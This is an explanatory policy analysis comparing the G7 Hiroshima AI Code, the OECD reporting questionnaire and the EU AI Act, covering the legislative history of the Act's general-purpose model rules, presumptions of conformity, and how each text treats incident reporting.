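Companies' answers lacked detail partly because the OECD often asked whether they did something, which they could answer truthfully without elaborating. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but said little about how they removed personal information from training data.

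Company reporting elsewhere gives little reason to expect more. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed any harm. The comparison isn't exact, since the OECD asks organisations detailed questions about AI and should get fuller answers than an annual report would contain. Even so, growth in the number of reports doesn't show how much they reveal.

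The OECD argues that common questions let companies learn from each other and let outsiders compare their answers. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Paula Goldman, an executive at Salesforce, argued in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that companies need a common framework because countries' rules are diverging. These accounts come from organisations that chose to take part, and Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, so they are better evidence that reporting can be useful than that it usually is.

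The case for peer learning mostly holds despite the objection. A small firm can copy a sensible method for assessing agents from another company's report even if that company applies the method carelessly, because the firm needs a clear description of the method more than proof that the company applies it well.

The reports are harder to defend as a way to compare companies. A customer choosing a supplier, or a government deciding whether voluntary measures are enough, needs to know what companies actually do. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness could look worse than one that hides it. But without some judgement of quality, a company with careful practices gains little over one with a well-written report. Tick-boxes make answers easier to count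 but no more reliable, and ticking a box takes less effort than describing a practice.

Bogen and colleagues proposed that organisations state which parts of a report had been independently audited, by whom and when, and what the auditors found. Readers could then tell tested claims from untested ones without the OECD having to inspect anyone. The OECD did not list such a requirement among the main changes in version 2.0, and it still publishes reports without verifying them. For now, the reports are useful for learning what companies regard as good practice, but they are weak evidence of how companies behave.

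### The Commission's part in the framework

As a G7 participant, the EU joined in the request to the OECD. The main public accounts of the framework mention no further contribution by the Commission or DG CONNECT. Neither was in the task force that advised on the questions, and the OECD's website for version 1 credits the support of "G7 Italia 2024 - OECD". When the OECD promoted the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, its co-hosts were Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

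These accounts don't rule out a smaller role for the Commission. Its officials may have commented on drafts through the G7's working group, or it may have helped pay for the OECD's work on AI, and public pages about the framework might not mention either.

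## How the code relates to the EU AI Act

When the G7 leaders announced the Hiroshima Code in October 2023, the European Commission wrote that the G7 texts would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" of the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. The Act would bind companies in the EU market, while the Code would offer voluntary guidance to developers everywhere. The Commission had kept its survey on the draft principles separate from the negotiations on the Act, but less than three weeks after the announcement, three governments brought the principles into those talks.

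### The French, German and Italian proposal

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many products. The Parliament wanted the Act to contain rules for these models, and the draft already did, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments wanted the negotiators to remove the rules.

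*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a paper by Italy, France and Germany, argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For the underlying models, the three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the Hiroshima principles. They objected to writing untested rules into law and wanted European developers to be able to compete.

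The compulsory part was the model card, which explains how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers would have to make one available for every foundation model. The three governments took their examples of its contents from existing industry practice: the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size), the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to that body, which should make suspected violations public.

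After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment. Until then, bad publicity would have been the main consequence of ignoring the code.

The proposal was stricter than the Hiroshima Code, which has no compulsory document and no supervisor. But it would have used the Code's principles in place of the law, which the Commission meant the Code to complement. The three governments had just helped to agree the Code as a stopgap until the law was in place. Their case also had a practical weakness. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot inspect or repair the model, so rules for applications alone would leave it responsible for faults it did not cause. The model card was meant to give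 that company the information it needed, but disclosing a fault doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

### What the final Act requires

The negotiators kept the rules in the law. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). The Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's original proposal, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. All providers of such models have duties, including keeping technical documentation. Providers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have further duties. The three governments had explicitly opposed such a two-tier approach.

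Article 55 contains the additional duties, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Hiroshima Code has a counterpart to each of these duties but no numerical threshold. According to CSIS, the Act as adopted in 2024 had a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the calculations used to train a model.

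Parts of the three-country paper survived in the AI Act in a different form. The technical documentation contains some of the same information as a model card, but the AI Office, the part of DG CONNECT that supervises general-purpose AI models, must keep it confidential. Providers can use a code to show that they meet their duties. Fines became possible a year after the duties took effect, but the date was fixed in advance and did not depend on companies first misbehaving.

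An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone those for general-purpose AI models. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine those providers |
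| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose AI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

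The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It can also do so if a provider gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

### Who influenced whom

When the Commission's survey opened in October 2023, Thierry Breton said that the Act's key principles "serve as inspiration for international approaches to AI regulation and governance", according to EU Reporter. In March 2024, CSIS reported that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act had said the Hiroshima Code directly inspired some of its sections. Neither source is disinterested. Breton was promoting the EU as a global standard-setter, and the Japanese government, which had led the Hiroshima process, funded the CSIS paper. CSIS also did not name the members it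 quoted.

The dates fit Breton's claim as far as general ideas go. The Commission proposed a risk-based law in April 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit, and the G7 also tells developers to take a risk-based approach. But the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the Code is almost entirely about them. The Parliament added duties for providers of foundation models in its negotiating position of June 2023. The G7 could therefore have drawn on an EU text when it drafted the principles, though not on one that the member states had accepted.

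The Code came out on 30 October, too late to have inspired the Parliament's June text but in time for the last weeks of negotiation. The three-country paper shows that people in those talks knew of the Hiroshima principles.

The best evidence for the members' claim is Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. It lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, and the list closely follows Action 1 of the Code. Both cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Both end with the same unusual risk, an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. The recital does not mention the G7, but two groups of drafters are unlikely to have produced that list independently.

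Some of the list is older than both texts. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by an American developer, describes the Code as building on commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments covered weapons, cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, but not the chain reaction. The wording therefore probably passed from Washington to the G7 and then to Brussels.

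This supports the members of Parliament, but on a narrower point than CSIS suggested. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but imposes no duties of its own. The direction of influence is much less clear for the duties in Article 55, because testing, security and incident reporting were already widely accepted by late 2023. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the Code built on existing policies across the G7, which also suggests that ideas moved both ways.

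### Article 56 and the presumption of conformity

The Act's legal link to texts like the Hiroshima Code is in Article 56, which requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice at EU level, "taking into account international approaches". (CSIS quotes the passage as part of Article 52, a number from before the final renumbering, and wrongly expands "GPAI" in this context as the Global Partnership on AI.) The AI Office must consider such approaches but need not adopt them, and the article does not name the Hiroshima Code.

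Some members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the Hiroshima Code was the best available starting point for the EU's codes of practice. If the G7 developed it far enough to meet EU requirements, they said, companies that followed it should receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would treat them as complying with the law unless there was evidence to the contrary. A developer could then have used one set of practices, and largely one set of documents, in Japan, the United States and the EU.

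CSIS backed the idea and argued that it would benefit governments as well as companies, since the other G7 members would get a chance to shape the language of EU rules. It expected a draft EU code by February 2025, which left the G7 about 11 months to turn its 11 general actions into tasks that someone could monitor. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a later CSIS paper, made the more modest suggestion that the EU could incorporate parts of the Hiroshima Code into its codes of practice or formally refer to it.

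The presumption did not come about. The G7 spent 2024 on the reporting questionnaire. Companies use it to describe what they do, but it does not make the Code's actions more specific, so gaps remained between the Code and what Article 56 requires. For example, an EU code of practice must address how detailed a provider's summary of its training content should be, whereas transparency about training data is one optional measure among several in the Hiroshima Code.

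The legal obstacle was greater. Under Article 55, providers get a presumption of conformity by following European harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Codes of practice have a weaker effect. EU legislators spelled this out in the 2026 amendment, writing that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026). The members of Parliament were therefore asking for the Hiroshima Code to have a status that even the EU's own code lacks.

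Nobody has that status for general-purpose AI models yet. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for them, according to the European Parliament briefing. In the meantime, a provider can rely on an EU code of practice or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Its evidence could include work done under the Hiroshima Code, but the Commission would judge that work against the Act.

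### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission released the EU Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Like the Hiroshima Code, it is voluntary, but companies sign it as a way of showing that they meet legal duties they already have. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the EU code into account when it sets a fine.

Independent experts led the drafting. The chairs named in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In an introduction to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters wrote that they continued to draw on "international approaches" under Article 56, research, industry practice and other EU codes, such as the one on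 disinformation. They did not mention the Hiroshima Code there. Citing it would not have made compliance with the G7's text count as compliance with the Act.

The EU Code of Practice is much more detailed than the Hiroshima Code. The Hiroshima Code asks for governance policies and staff training, while Commitment 8 of the EU code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company must assign each role, describe the arrangement in its safety framework, and give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power.

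In October 2026 DG CONNECT published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk, with a checklist for companies. Its summary refers to EU law and to good practice in other safety-critical industries, but not to the Hiroshima Code. The publication record names DG CONNECT, which the Commission's announcements about the G7 texts do not.

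### How much the OECD questionnaire overlaps with EU rules

A company that answers to the AI Office may also want to file a public report with the OECD, and being able to use the same material for both would save work. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice taken together. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reported that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

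The second percentage applies only to the questions counted in the first, so overall alignment is lower than either figure alone suggests. Of every 100 questions, 80 would deal with matters that EU rules cover, and about 46 of those would align strongly or partly with the rules. Another 34 would share a subject with the rules but match them poorly or not at all, and 20 would fall outside them. The figures don't show how many of the 46 align strongly, which matters to a company hoping to reuse a document without rewriting it.

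CeSIA compared the questionnaire's questions, not companies' answers or behaviour, with EU requirements. The comparison shows how much of the questionnaire has an equivalent in EU rules, but not how much of those rules the questionnaire covers, so a questionnaire with a single question could score 100% and still leave out nearly everything in the Act.

Ségerie and Salter conclude that evidence that a company has prepared for the Act can serve as a basis for its OECD report. Using an OECD report as a basis for preparing for the Act would be much riskier, because a company could answer every question by describing general policies, as many did in 2025, and still lack the evaluations and documentation that the Act requires.

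### One incident under three texts

Incident reporting is one of the subjects on which the code and the EU AI Act look most alike. An example of an incident would be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk helping an attacker shut down part of a country's electricity grid.

| | Hiroshima Code | OECD questionnaire | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Developers of the most advanced systems, voluntarily | Organisations that choose to take part | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, by law |
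| What they provide | Information about the incident and the risk | A description of how they manage incidents | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |
| Who sees it | Other developers and public authorities, as appropriate | Anyone | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| When | No deadline | In the next report, normally within 12 months | "Without undue delay" |
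| What follows from silence | No penalty | No penalty, but a participant may lose its place on the OECD's brand page | A possible fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer that tells nobody about the attack is not following the Hiroshima Code, but nobody is responsible for detecting this. During the Commission's survey, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties raised the related concern that people harmed by an AI system would be unable to complain to a regulator or go to court under the G7 principles (Shrishak, 2023, *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*).

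The questionnaire would probably reveal nothing about the attack on the grid. Its questions cover how an organisation handles incidents in general, so the developer could truthfully describe a sound procedure without mentioning the one time the procedure failed.

Only the Act obliges the developer to report this incident. It doesn't give model providers a fixed number of days, but it separately gives providers of high-risk AI systems 15 days in most cases, ten if someone has died, and two for the gravest cases, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These providers report to national authorities or, for many systems built by the same company as the underlying model, to the AI Office. The deadlines will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the first rules defining and governing high-risk systems begin to apply.

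A drawback of the Act is that the AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential. This protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but customers and researchers could remain unaware of an incident that the regulator knows about in detail. The public OECD reports may not disclose it either, because they don't have to cover individual incidents.

The Commission's word "complement" best describes the code's role outside the EU market. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and it requires most of them to appoint a representative there. A developer that offers nothing in the EU has no duties under the Act, and the Hiroshima Code may be the only one of these texts under which it is asked to report incidents.
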